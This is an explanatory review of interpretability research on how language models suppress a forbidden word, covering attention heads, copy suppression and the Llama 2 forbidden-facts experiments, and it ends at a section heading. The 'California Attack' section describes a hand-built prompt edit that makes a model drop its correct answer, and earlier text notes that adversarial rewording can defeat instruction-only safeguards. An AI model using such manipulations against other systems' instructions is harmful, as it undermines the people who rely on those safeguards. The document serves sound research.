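# How language models suppress a forbidden concept: a separate mechanism or a weaker version of the one that produces it

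## The question and the rival accounts

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Chat assistants use these probabilities to produce their answers one token at a time. Users often rely on negative instructions, which tell the assistant to leave something out of its answer, such as a word, a subject or a piece of confidential information. These instructions usually work but sometimes fail. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside models, have only recently begun to ask how these instructions work.

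*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) opens with a user who asks for the capital of France and adds that the answer should not contain the word "Paris". "Paris" would otherwise be the obvious next word, but in a compliant model the instruction lowers its probability, and the model writes something like "the city on the Seine" instead. Suppression is this drop in a model's probability of producing a concept when an instruction forbids it. Models sometimes answer "Paris" anyway, and Rana's paper studies those failures.

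Something inside the model must differ between the two prompts. The components that would have produced "Paris" may contribute less. Or they may contribute as much as before, while other components that play no part in producing the word counteract them. A third possibility is that "Paris" keeps all its support but loses to an alternative that has more. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) gives a practical reason to care. If a prohibited concept stays active behind a compliant answer, a small perturbation or an adversarial rewording may bring it back, which would help explain why instruction-only safeguards are fragile.

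### How a transformer arrives at a word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each have an attention part and a feed-forward part. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers used for much of the groundwork, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

At every token position the model maintains a running vector, the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the token's embedding (the vector that represents the token at the input) and the outputs of all the layers so far. No layer replaces this vector. Each one reads from it, computes something and adds the result. After $L$ layers the vector at a given position is therefore

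$$h = e + \sum_{i=1}^{L} (a_i + m_i)$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a_i$ is the output of the attention part of layer $i$ and $m_i$ is the output of its feed-forward part.

Layers can only add to the residual stream, so what one component writes stays there until another adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and neurons do this as a kind of memory management, reading information and writing its negative. Their evidence was only a few suggestive patterns in the weights, but it makes a component that suppresses a word less surprising.

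An *attention head* copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to it. The better a key matches the query, the more attention weight that position receives, and the weights add up to 1. The head also computes a value vector at each position, averages the values by weight, passes the average through an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it writes. Suppose a head helps to produce "Paris" by copying information from the position of "France". If "Paris" is forbidden, the head could write less towards it because it attends less to "France", or because it attends as much as before but the value vector there has changed.

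The *feed-forward network*, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position without using the vectors at other positions. Each of its thousands of neurons adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the neuron's activity. An MLP at the answer position can respond to the words "do not" only after attention heads have carried information about them to that position.

At the last position the model rescales the final vector and takes its dot product with one stored vector per token. The resulting scores are the *logits*. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

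$$p(t) = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits affect the output, so adding 1 to every logit leaves it unchanged, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out. The final vector is a sum of what the components wrote, so once the rescaling is fixed, each logit is also a sum of the amounts that individual components contributed for or against the token.

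### Three accounts of the same drop

Let X be the forbidden word, and let the *promoting pathway* be the components that raise the probability of X when nothing forbids it. There are three accounts of how models suppress X.

- On the *shared-pathway account*, the instruction works by making the promoting pathway contribute less. Nothing has to write against X.
- On the *separate-suppressor account*, the promoting pathway runs as before while components outside it write against X.
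- On the *replacement account*, the model builds an alternative and promotes it until it outcompetes X. X itself may lose no support.

In a toy example with two candidate tokens and no instruction, X has a logit of 12 and its rival has 9. The difference of 3 gives X a probability of $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or 0.95. An instruction forbidding X then lowers that probability to 0.05, which requires a logit difference of −3. Either account can explain this change.

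| | Promoters write to X | Suppressor writes to X | Logit of X | Logit of rival | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 12 | 0 | 12 | 9 | 0.95 |
| Shared pathway | 6 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 0.05 |
| Separate suppressor | 12 | −6 | 6 | 9 | 0.05 |
| Replacement | 12 | 0 | 12 | 15 | 0.05 |

Someone who sees only how often the model produces X cannot tell these accounts apart. The shared pathway and the separate suppressor give identical final logits, so even a complete list of output probabilities would not distinguish them. Replacement is slightly easier to detect. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, logits of 12 and 15 would give the same probabilities as logits of 6 and 9. But a real vocabulary has other tokens to compare with X. X would be about 55 times as likely as a third token with a logit of 2 if X's logit were 6, and about 22,000 times as likely if it were 12. This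 comparison works only if the instruction leaves the third token's logit unchanged, which is not guaranteed.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same difficulty in the metrics researchers use. A word's log-probability can rise because its own logit rose or because the top competing logits fell, and Heimersheim and Nanda suspect that these two changes have different mechanisms. They trust the difference between two logits most, but it can also rise because one logit rose or the other fell, so they advise checking each logit separately.

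Each account can also be partly right. If the promoters' contribution falls from 12 to 10, a suppressor writes −2 and the rival rises to 11, X again ends up 3 below its rival, with probability 0.05. Saying that one account is right for a given model is therefore a claim about how much of the suppression it explains.

### Measurements inside the model

*Direct logit attribution* splits a token's final logit into the amounts that each component wrote towards or against it. Rana's version is typical. The contribution of a component with output $o$ at the answer position is

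$$c(X) = \frac{\gamma \odot o}{\mathrm{rms}(h)} \cdot W_U[X]$$

where $W_U[X]$ is the stored vector for X, and $\gamma$ and $\mathrm{rms}(h)$ belong to the final rescaling, which Rana holds fixed at its real value so that the contributions of all components add up to the logit. In the toy example, attribution would return 6 for the promoters under the shared-pathway account, and 12 for the promoters and −6 for the suppressor under the separate-suppressor account.

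This test is not decisive because the technique, as *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes it, measures only a component's direct effect on the output. It misses any component that affects X only by changing what later components do. The comparison also has to be between a prompt with the ban and the same prompt without it, because a head that writes −6 against X in both cases explains none of the drop.

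Researchers often split a single head's attribution by the position it copied from, which shows whether the push against X came from the question or from the ban. They also often use the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final step to the residual stream of an earlier layer to estimate what the model would produce if it stopped there.

*Activation patching* changes a model's internal activations, whereas attribution only reads them. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to the technique for non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt again and replaces the activation at one layer and position with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes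 the two prompts.

For a forbidden word, the natural pair of prompts is the same question with and without the ban. Copying an activation from the unrestricted run into the restricted one tests whether the suppression needed the activation that was replaced. Copying in the other direction tests whether the restricted run's activation is enough to suppress the word by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions can give different results. If either of two components can suppress the word alone, undoing one of them changes nothing, and a researcher who patches only in that direction will miss both. If the suppression needs both, copying only one component's activation into the unrestricted run has no effect. A finer variant, *path patching*, lets the copied activation affect only one chosen later component, which shows whether a component acts on the output directly or through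 others.

*Ablation* means switching a component off and measuring the change in output. The crudest way is to set the component's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, so they replaced each component's output with its average over a reference set of sentences. When they removed all the heads that normally copied the right name into the answer, the model's preference for that name dropped by only 5%, because backup heads copied it instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a later study in which backups compensated for about 70% of a lost contribution. A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component did little.

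Components that work against the correct answer also make it harder to list the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. A list that includes only half of the components that promote the answer, and none that oppose it, can seem to account for the model's whole performance. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this problem as unsolved.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a concept from a model's activations. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes probing more generally as training an auxiliary predictor to decode a labelled property from an internal vector. Ramnauth and Scassellati use the standard form $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the activation vector, $\sigma$ maps the score to the range from 0 to 1, and the researchers fit $w$ and $b$ separately for each concept. A successful probe shows that information about X can be recovered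 from $h$, but not that the model uses it, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) classes probing as correlational. Rana makes a similar reservation about attention weights, which show how information is routed but not whether it had any effect. When a ban names X, the word is also in the prompt, so some trace of it should be readable on all three accounts.

### A controller that acts through the shared pathway

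The distinction between "the same mechanism" and "a separate mechanism" is less sharp than the table suggests, because under either account some component has to read the words of the ban and carry their effect to the position where the answer forms. If having such a component were enough to count as a separate mechanism, the separate-suppressor account would be true by definition. The accounts differ in where the effect of the instruction enters. It may enter upstream of the promoters, so that they contribute less, or as an opposing term that leaves them unchanged, or in the logit of a rival answer.

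Wang and colleagues studied a case in which this distinction matters. They examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences of one pattern, such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The promoters are attention heads called Name Movers, which attend to names earlier in the sentence and copy them into the answer. Four other heads, the S-Inhibition heads (S for subject), attend to the second "John" and write a signal that enters the Name Movers' queries. This signal turns the Name Movers' attention away from "John", mostly by marking the position to avoid and to a lesser extent by carrying the name itself. When Wang and colleagues replaced the signal with one from sentences about three unrelated people, the Name Movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary".

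A dedicated set of heads, the S-Inhibition heads, thus controls which name the model suppresses, but these heads affect the answer through the Name Movers. A researcher who used only direct logit attribution would see the Name Movers contributing less to "John" and might conclude that nothing else was involved, while one who traced only the S-Inhibition heads might conclude that suppression has a separate mechanism. By the definitions above, this is the shared-pathway account with a separate controller, because a component counts as a separate suppressor only to the extent that it lowers the logit of X without acting through the promoters.

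The same circuit also contains components of the other kind, called Negative Name Movers, which lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. In GPT-2 small they attend to all the names, and Wang and colleagues guess that they hedge the prediction to limit the penalty for mistakes. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the analysis on the larger GPT-2 Medium and found a more selective head. It attends only to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, apparently without interfering with the Name Movers, and it affected the margin between the two names more than any other head did. So one model can use both routes at once on a single task. However, the cue in these sentences is a repeated name, and an explicit prohibition might take a different route.

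Merullo and colleagues also found a task in which the controller fails. When GPT-2 Medium is asked for the colour of one object among three, its inhibition heads activate but spread their signal over all the colours, which doesn't help. The researchers adjusted four middle-layer heads to make the circuit behave as it does in the names task. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the names circuit, so the promoters could already do the job when given a better signal.

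Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, come closer to an explicit "not". They gave Google's open model Gemma 3-12B pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", and analysed the cases where it switched to a suitable alternative answer. The negation shifted the residual stream at the last position in nearly the same direction whatever the question was about (the average cosine similarity to the mean shift reached 0.853, where 1 is perfect agreement). Subtracting this direction, which they call the negation signal, restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The signal fits the description of a controller.

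Downstream, the signal weakens the shared pathway and strengthens a replacement. Heads that normally retrieve "Madrid" attend less to "Spain" and support "Madrid" less. Other heads strengthen the general category, city names, and certain MLP neurons promote a particular city, such as "Paris". Yoon and colleagues found that the change in retrieval is mainly in where the heads attend, while the information available at "Spain" stays much the same. In about half of cases, subtracting the signal did not restore the original answer, so suppression may have effects that a single direction at a single position does not capture.

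The order of the layers can make the two accounts even harder to distinguish. Suppose a head in a middle layer writes against "Paris", leaving less of the "Paris" signal for later MLPs to amplify. The head is a suppressor, and the MLPs are promoters that contribute less. Path patching can divide the effect between them, but no single label is right for the whole effect.

The answer also depends on whether a study examines layers, heads or directions. Suppose a layer has two heads that write +5 and +1 towards X without the ban, and +5 and −2 with it. The layer's total falls from 6 to 3, which looks like a weaker promoter, but the second head has switched from promoting X to opposing it. A single head can also suppress one token and promote another, and which tokens it suppresses can change with the input. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines a model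 that fills in Sudoku-like grids of digits, and describes heads that specialise in particular rows or columns. Such a head lowers the logits of digits already present in its region and raises those of absent ones. Ablating one of these heads changed the logits of its target digits by about 1.4, compared with −0.17 for control digits. A head's output is also a vector that can combine a direction favouring X with one opposing it, so a study of directions and a study of heads may disagree without either being wrong.

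### Banning a word, banning a topic, negating and refusing

The experiments that bear on the question use several tasks, and a result from one need not carry over to the next.

A model that is forbidden to use a word can still refer to the concept. If the banned word is "Paris", the model can write "the city on the Seine", but it can hardly do so without using what it knows about Paris. Some of the processing that produces the word presumably has to continue, at least up to the point where knowledge about the city is turned into its name. A banned word is also easy to measure because it has only a few spellings. Rana counts "Paris" in several capitalisations, with and without a leading space, and leaves out "Parisian".

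A ban on a topic covers more than a single word. Ramnauth and Scassellati ask a model to describe an arctic environment and add "Do not mention white bear", or, more strictly, rule out any allusion to a large white mammal of the region. No single logit measures compliance with such a ban, because the concept has aliases ("polar bear", "arctic bear") and related concepts. A description of a kitchen without the word "knife", for example, can still be full of cutting boards and chopping. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) also uses topic bans to test for rebound, a rise in the probability of X that the ban itself causes.

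Ramnauth and Scassellati distinguish negating a proposition, as in "not dangerous", which changes the conditions under which a statement is true, from banning a concept, which keeps it out of the output. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, study prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", which the model must complete with some other animal. Because the task requires an alternative, finding that a model promotes one is less surprising here than under a ban, which the model could often satisfy by rephrasing to avoid the word.

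Zhou and colleagues also use the terms differently. In their "Suppression" hypothesis, the model first promotes everything related to the subject and then pushes down what the negation excludes, which resembles the separate-suppressor account. In their "Construction" hypothesis, the model builds a representation of "not an amphibian" and promotes answers from that, which is close to replacement. They report evidence of both mechanisms in the two models they analyzed, with construction more prominent.

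Refusal is less similar to suppressing a single concept. A model that declines a request replaces its entire reply, and the components responsible might respond to a prohibition on any subject. To control for this possibility, Ramnauth and Scassellati banned an unrelated concept ("Do not mention flowers") and measured attention to the tokens of the original target. Averaged over the model, attention to those tokens was barely higher when the ban named the target than when it named something else (p = 0.55), though with only six degrees of freedom the test could easily have missed a real difference. Without such a control, researchers can still mistake a general reaction to "do not" for suppression of the specific concept.

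## Heads that suppress a word: GPT-2 and Llama 2

One of the most detailed accounts of a suppressing component describes a single attention head in GPT-2 small that suppresses words in ordinary text, where nothing prohibits them. A few months after that account was published, another group explicitly told Llama 2 not to use a word and found heads that behave similarly. Both models are old (OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and Meta released Llama 2 in 2023), so the results may not apply to current assistants, but they show how a suppressor can work and how it can depend on the components it opposes.

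### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied L10H7, head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero. It is one of the Negative Name Movers in the names circuit, which lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Earlier researchers had seen it only in narrow tasks, where it seemed to make the right answer less likely. McDougall and colleagues argue that it has one main role across all kinds of text, which they call copy suppression.

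Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the text. L10H7 then attends from the last position back to "love" and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love". This leaves more probability for the right continuation, "war".

To check what the head writes, the researchers fed it each token in GPT-2 small's vocabulary. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten whose logits it lowered most in 78.24% of cases.

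The head's attention is more relevant to suppression because it depends on what the model is about to produce. The researchers built a query from the stored output vector for a single token, which is roughly what the residual stream contains when earlier layers predict that token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best-matching key belonged to the same token. The match was much worse when they built the query from the token's input representation, which signals only that the token is present. So L10H7 attends to words that earlier layers are promoting, rather than simply to repeated words.

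McDougall and colleagues then estimated how much of the head's behaviour this explains. They deleted everything the head does except the two patterns above, and compared the damage with the damage from removing the head's direct effect altogether:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

Each $D$ is the average KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the altered model's predictions and the original's. The result was 76.9%, but the same procedure explained only 45% when the researchers measured the absolute change in the model's prediction error instead. Parts of the procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, although L10H7 scored highest when the researchers applied the full procedure.

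The head often suppresses related tokens as well as the exact one that appeared. After the text mentions "prisons", for instance, it may suppress "prison" most strongly. A ban on "Paris" must similarly cover the word's different spellings.

L10H7 is a separate suppressor by the definitions given earlier, because most of its effect on the model's prediction error goes directly to the output. But it still depends on the promoting pathway. The head tends to attend only weakly to "love" if nothing promotes it, and it suppresses the word more when earlier layers promote it more strongly. The effect is also modest. In the names task, L10H7 and its companion L11H10 lower the right name's score, but not by enough to change GPT-2 small's top prediction, which a ban on a one-word answer has to do.

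Copy suppression makes experiments on bans harder to interpret. The question "What is the capital of France?" does not contain the word "Paris", so a copy-suppressing head has no earlier occurrence to attend to. Adding "do not say Paris" provides one, so part of the resulting drop in the probability of "Paris" could come from the mention of the word rather than the prohibition. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need not only prompts with and without the ban but also one that mentions "Paris" without forbidding it.

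### Self-repair

Backup heads taking over after an ablation is one example of self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to produce such backups. The paper also found that late MLPs lower the probability of whichever token is currently most likely, so attention heads are not the only components that suppress the leading answer.

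Copy suppression produces self-repair almost automatically. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an early component that adds $x$ to a token's logit and a later one that responds by adding $-0.7x$, for a combined contribution of $0.3x$. If the experimenter removes the first component, the second may have nothing left to suppress, so its $-0.7x$ disappears too. The logit then falls by only $0.3x$, although the first component's contribution under direct logit attribution is $x$. The paper calls this effect anti-erasure and reports it in both attention heads and small sets of MLP neurons.

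McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the self-repair in GPT-2 small's names task comes from copy suppression. They ablated the three Name Mover heads and recorded how each later head's contribution changed. L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of the compensation, because they stopped suppressing a name that the Name Movers no longer promoted. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which, unlike L10H7 and L11H10, attend to a name less while the Name Movers are predicting it. After the ablation, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it into the answer.

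The signal that passes from the Name Movers to the suppressing heads is only partly understood. The part of the Name Movers' output that points along the predicted name's output vector affected L10H7's attention slightly less than the remaining part did, so L10H7 seems to respond to more than the predicted name. McDougall and colleagues write that they are not sure what the remaining part represents.

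Self-repair can mislead an experimenter who removes either promoters or suppressors. In the earlier toy example, the promoters added 12 to the logit of X and a separate suppressor subtracted 6. If the suppressor always subtracts half of what the promoters add, removing the promoters lowers the logit by only 6, so they look half as important as they are. Suppressors can also compensate for each other. When L10H7 is removed, L11H10 suppresses more because more of the prediction is left for it to respond to.

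### Suppressing heads in other models

McDougall and colleagues also found copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2 Medium, and weaker ones in Pythia, a family of open models built for research. They did not work out the mechanism in these models. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) later searched for such heads much more widely by examining the weights without running the models on any text.

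Their method computes, for each head, the matrix

$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

where $E$ holds the input vectors of all tokens, $W_{VO}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $U$ holds the output vectors. The entry for "France" and "Paris" estimates how much the head raises "Paris" when it attends to "France". To test a relation such as country to capital, Elhelo and Geva count the share of known pairs in which the second token is among the head's highest scores for the first. For the suppressive version of the relation they reverse the signs, and a head qualifies if at least 15% of pairs pass.

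They applied this to 20 relations in six models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B. Of the heads that implemented any relation, between 20% and 36% implemented at least one suppressive one. The method recovered the known name-suppressing heads in GPT-2 small, which is some evidence that it finds the right heads. Unlike copy suppression, it also covers the suppression of words that don't appear in the prompt. For example, a head could make "Paris" less likely after attending to "France", even if the prompt never mentions "Paris".

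Suppressing weights are common, but we can't tell from these numbers whether a model uses them when a word is banned. The method ignores where a head attends, and a head that could make "Paris" less likely won't do so if it attends elsewhere. In addition, Elhelo and Geva's causal tests were on heads that promote words. Removing the country-to-capital heads from Pythia 12B cut its accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%.

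*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models, trained only to sort lists, in which copying and copy-suppressing heads work in parallel. The suppressing head cannot read the copying head's output, so it cannot be correcting a prediction that the copying head has already made. Instead, it attends to the same tokens and slightly adjusts the result. In GPT-2 small, suppression depends on earlier components having promoted the word, but this can't be assumed of other models and has to be checked in each one.

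McDougall and colleagues did not know why such heads form, but one of their guesses was that early heads learn to copy words naively and later heads form to suppress that copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gives this guess some support. In models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, heads were already writing the repeated name early in training, which made the models' predictions worse, and suppression developed later. In each mature model, the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the right name attended from the last position to the second occurrence of the repeated name. The average attention weights were 0.934, 0.336 and 0.527. This attention pattern alone does not show that a head is a suppressor, because the S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small attend to the same place and act through the Name Movers.

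A head that suppresses copying in general may be poorly suited to excluding one particular word. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) discusses heads that help a model state a known fact when the prompt contains a false version of it. One hypothesis is that these heads suppress copying of the false answer. But if they suppress all copying, they will also work against a true answer that is in the prompt. Explicit negation also seems to involve some direct suppression, since Zhou and colleagues found that mid-layer attention writes weakly against "Y" in phrases of the form "not Y".

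### The forbidden-fact experiment

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a model is explicitly told not to say a particular word. (This is not the group that traced the names circuit.) They used the chat versions of Llama 2, mainly the 7-billion-parameter model. The system message, which sets the assistant's behaviour before the user's text, describes an obedient assistant that answers truthfully with a single word and no punctuation. It then adds, "However, you are not allowed to say the forbidden word", followed by the word. The user's text begins a factual sentence, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of".

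If the forbidden word is "California", the two instructions conflict, because the truthful answer is forbidden. The control prompt is identical except that it forbids a different word, which can be related, such as "Florida", or unrelated, such as "floor". Like the "flowers" ban that Ramnauth and Scassellati used, this control should cancel out any general reaction to being forbidden something. It does not solve the problem of mention, however, because "California" appears in the system message only when it is forbidden.

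The dataset contained 2,634 prompts adapted from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements. Wang and colleagues kept only facts that the model answered correctly with more than 50% probability when a different word was banned. They also required the ban on the right answer to cut its odds at least a hundredfold, so the experiment covers only cases where suppression works well. The average cut was more than a thousandfold, though this selection probably raised the average.

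The researchers measured changes in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which fit the structure of the model better than probabilities do because changing one token's logit while the others stay fixed changes its log-odds by the same amount. The log-odds of the right answer fell by an average of 3.055 on a base-10 scale, equivalent to lowering its logit by about 7.

They then divided the residual stream at the last position into 1,057 components: the initial embedding, the outputs of 1,024 attention heads, and the outputs of 32 MLPs. To rank them, they used a simple form of activation patching that they call first-order patching. Let $p_c$ be a prompt that forbids the right answer $a$, and $p_{nc}$ the matching control. If $r_i(p)$ is the output of component $i$ on prompt $p$, the importance of that component is

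$$I_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{LO}_a\Big(r_i(p_c) + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(p_{nc})\Big) - \mathrm{LO}_a\Big(\sum_j r_j(p_{nc})\Big)\right]$$

Here $\mathrm{LO}_a$ is the log-odds of the right answer that the model would compute from a given sum of component outputs, and the average is over pairs of prompts. The experimenter starts with the sum from the control run, replaces one component's output with its output from the run with the real ban while keeping all the others fixed, and computes how far the log-odds fall.

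No single component came close to explaining the effect. The top-ranked one, head L18H9, cut the odds by a factor of about 2.3 on its own. When the researchers swapped in the components cumulatively, in order of rank, the first 35 (28 attention heads and 7 MLPs) produced as much suppression as all 1,057. An earlier abstract of *Forbidden Facts* gives 41 instead of 35. The corresponding count was 36 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 34 in the 70-billion-parameter model, although both have many more components.

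Once the first 35 components are in place, the other 1,022 have a combined effect of roughly zero, because some strengthen the suppression and others weaken it. As the researchers added more components, the suppression grew beyond the real effect, then dropped sharply when they reached the lowest-ranked ones, which raise the odds of the forbidden answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this problem with one-sided lists of components.

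When Llama 2 was forbidden to give the right answer, it usually gave the next-ranked candidate that wasn't a close variant of it. If the control run ranked "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis" in that order, forbidding "Football" typically produced "Tennis". Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the suppression comes mostly from suppressor heads, which push down the right answer and its close variants. The pattern counts against the replacement account, because a model that built a new alternative would not be especially likely to produce the old runner-up. But it fits the shared-pathway account equally well, because weakening the components that promote "Football" would probably weaken "Futbol" too and leave "Tennis" on top.

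### What the Llama 2 heads attend to and write

The most important heads resemble the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small. The top ten gave the forbidden word 19.64% of their attention on average, compared with 0.86% for the remaining heads. To see what the heads write, Wang and colleagues computed a suppression score from the weights:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{i \neq j}\big[R(i \to i) - R(i \to j)\big]$$

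where $R(i \to j)$ is the head's effect on token $j$ when it receives the embedding of token $i$. A negative score means that the head tends to lower whatever token it reads more than it lowers other tokens. The top ten heads averaged −1.22, and the others averaged 0.12.

This score depends only on the weights, so it doesn't involve a ban. The top heads therefore already tend to suppress the words they attend to. The instruction doesn't have to create this tendency, and may only have to direct their attention to the forbidden word.

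The averages hide large differences between heads, as four of the researchers' examples show.

| Head | Rank by importance | Attention to forbidden word | Suppression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L18H9 | 1st | 57.1% | −2.5 |
| L31H27 | 12th | 0.04% | −0.4 |
| L19H13 | 71st | 8.4% | −0.6 |
| L29H19 | 1,050th | 3.2% | +1.5 |

L18H9 looks like a textbook suppressor. L31H27 is also among the 35 but hardly attends to the forbidden word, so it must suppress the right answer in some other way. L19H13 attends to the forbidden word far more than L31H27 and has a more negative score, but it is not among the 35. Searching for suppressors by attention and weights alone would therefore select some of the wrong heads.

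The top heads also attended most to the forbidden word when it was the right answer (like "California" in the bridge example), less when it was a related word (like "Florida"), and least when it was unrelated (like "floor"). The ban is equally explicit in all three cases, so its wording cannot be the only thing that guides attention in at least some heads.

Copy suppression could explain this. The system message comes before the question, and a head can attend only to earlier positions, so the question can't affect the key at the forbidden word, but it can affect the query at the last position. If that query carries the model's current prediction, "California", it will match the key of a banned "California" well, a banned "Florida" less well, and a banned "floor" hardly at all. On this reading, the suppressors would still be separate components, but they would depend on the promoting pathway's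 output and suppress X most strongly when the promoters support it.

Another experiment complicates this reading. The researchers took the query from a run that forbade the right answer and used it to compute attention to the forbidden word from a control run. For L18H9, the resulting attention closely followed the original across prompts ($R^2 = 0.84$), even though the forbidden word was different. A simple match between the predicted word and the forbidden word would not produce this. Perhaps the query carries a more general signal that the expected answer is forbidden. For the second-ranked head, L27H29, the agreement was much weaker ($R^2 = 0.35$), so its attention depends more on which word is forbidden.

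A direct test would weaken the promoters and check whether the suppressors attend less to the forbidden word, as McDougall and colleagues did with the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues report no such test, so it is still only an inference from attention patterns that Llama 2's suppressors depend on its promoters.

### The California Attack

L27H29 tends to attend to the token "California" even when the ban names something else. Since the head lowers the probability of tokens it attends to, Wang and colleagues reasoned that an innocent mention of the state might be enough to suppress the word "California". In the bridge prompt with "floor" as the forbidden word, they changed "You are an obedient assistant" to "You are an obedient assistant from California". The probability of the right answer fell from 96.3% to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer.

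They then reversed the effect step by step, by replacing the outputs of the top suppressing components with their values from the unaltered prompt.

| Condition | Probability of "California" |
|---|---|
| "floor" forbidden | 96.3% |
| "from California" added | 17.7% |
| Top suppressor head restored | 37.3% |
| Top three heads restored | 59.9% |
| Top three heads and top four MLPs restored | 94.3% |

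This is good causal evidence that the components identified using real bans also produce the mistaken suppression. But the MLPs account for a large share of the recovery, and the researchers focused on the heads and left the MLPs for future work.

The attack is also a rough check on how mentioning a word affects its odds. The prompt mentions "California" without forbidding it, yet the word's odds fall by a factor of about 120, compared with an average of more than 1,000 for real bans. So some of the apparent effect of a ban may come from the word appearing in a prompt that forbids something. The evidence is thin, however, because the researchers built the example by hand around a word that one head favours, and in most prompts mentioning a word makes a model more likely to repeat it.

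The same two added words also worked on the 13-billion-parameter model. It had given "California" 93.91% probability, but with the added words it preferred to begin with "Sure thing!". Wang and colleagues found no version that worked on the 70-billion-parameter model. They suggest that the larger model may have cleaner circuits, but add that they analysed its attention in less detail and may not have tried hard enough.

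A few lines of ordinary code could keep a program from printing one word, but Llama 2 uses dozens of dissimilar components to do it, and several of them follow unreliable rules of thumb. After a moderate amount of effort, the researchers could not fully explain the attention of even one suppressing head. They argue that if such a simple behaviour is this hard to explain, some major goals of interpretability, including guarantees about how a model will behave, may be very difficult or impossible to reach. They allow that more capable models may have simpler mechanisms, or that heads and MLPs may be the wrong units in which to look for a simple description.

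A fair reply to the pessimism is that the attack came from studying the heads. The researchers examined what the heads attend to, predicted a failure that nobody would have guessed from the model's answers, and confirmed it. That is a limited success for interpretability. It falls well short of predicting every case in which a ban succeeds or fails, and a safety guarantee would need something closer to that. But this more modest understanding may be enough to decide between the accounts of suppression.

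### What first-order patching leaves out

Like direct logit attribution, first-order patching misses a component's indirect effects, because it freezes every other component. The S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small control which name the model suppresses, but they would score close to zero on this measure if they wrote nothing directly for or against a name. Llama 2 probably has such components too, because L18H9 attends fully to the forbidden word only after earlier layers have added information both at that word and at the last position. The components that add this information are part of the mechanism, but they need not be among the 35.

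The freezing prevents self-repair from distorting the ranking, because later components cannot respond. For the same reason, the ranking does not predict what would happen if someone removed the 35 components from a running model, where other components might compensate for the loss.

A more serious limitation is that the importance score does not distinguish a component that begins to oppose X from one that supports it less. In the toy example, the promoters' contribution falls from 12 to 6 under the shared-pathway account, while a suppressor's contribution falls from 0 to −6 under the separate-suppressor account. Swapping either output into the control run lowers the log-odds of X by 6, so both components would receive the same rank and both could appear in the list of 35.

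The weights and attention patterns suggest that several of the top heads, especially L18H9, actively suppress the word. The published analysis does not show whether heads like L31H27 and the seven MLPs do the same. Any of them might instead be part of the pathway that normally retrieves "California", and rank highly only because it contributes less when the word is forbidden. Settling this would require measuring each component's contribution to the right answer in the control run, as well as the difference between the two runs. Those measurements would also be the starting point for testing whether promoters and suppressors overlap. Wang and colleagues describe the 35 components as a circuit that interferes with factual recall, but they do not report whether any of them also contribute to that recall.

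## A banned one-word answer in Qwen2.5-7B

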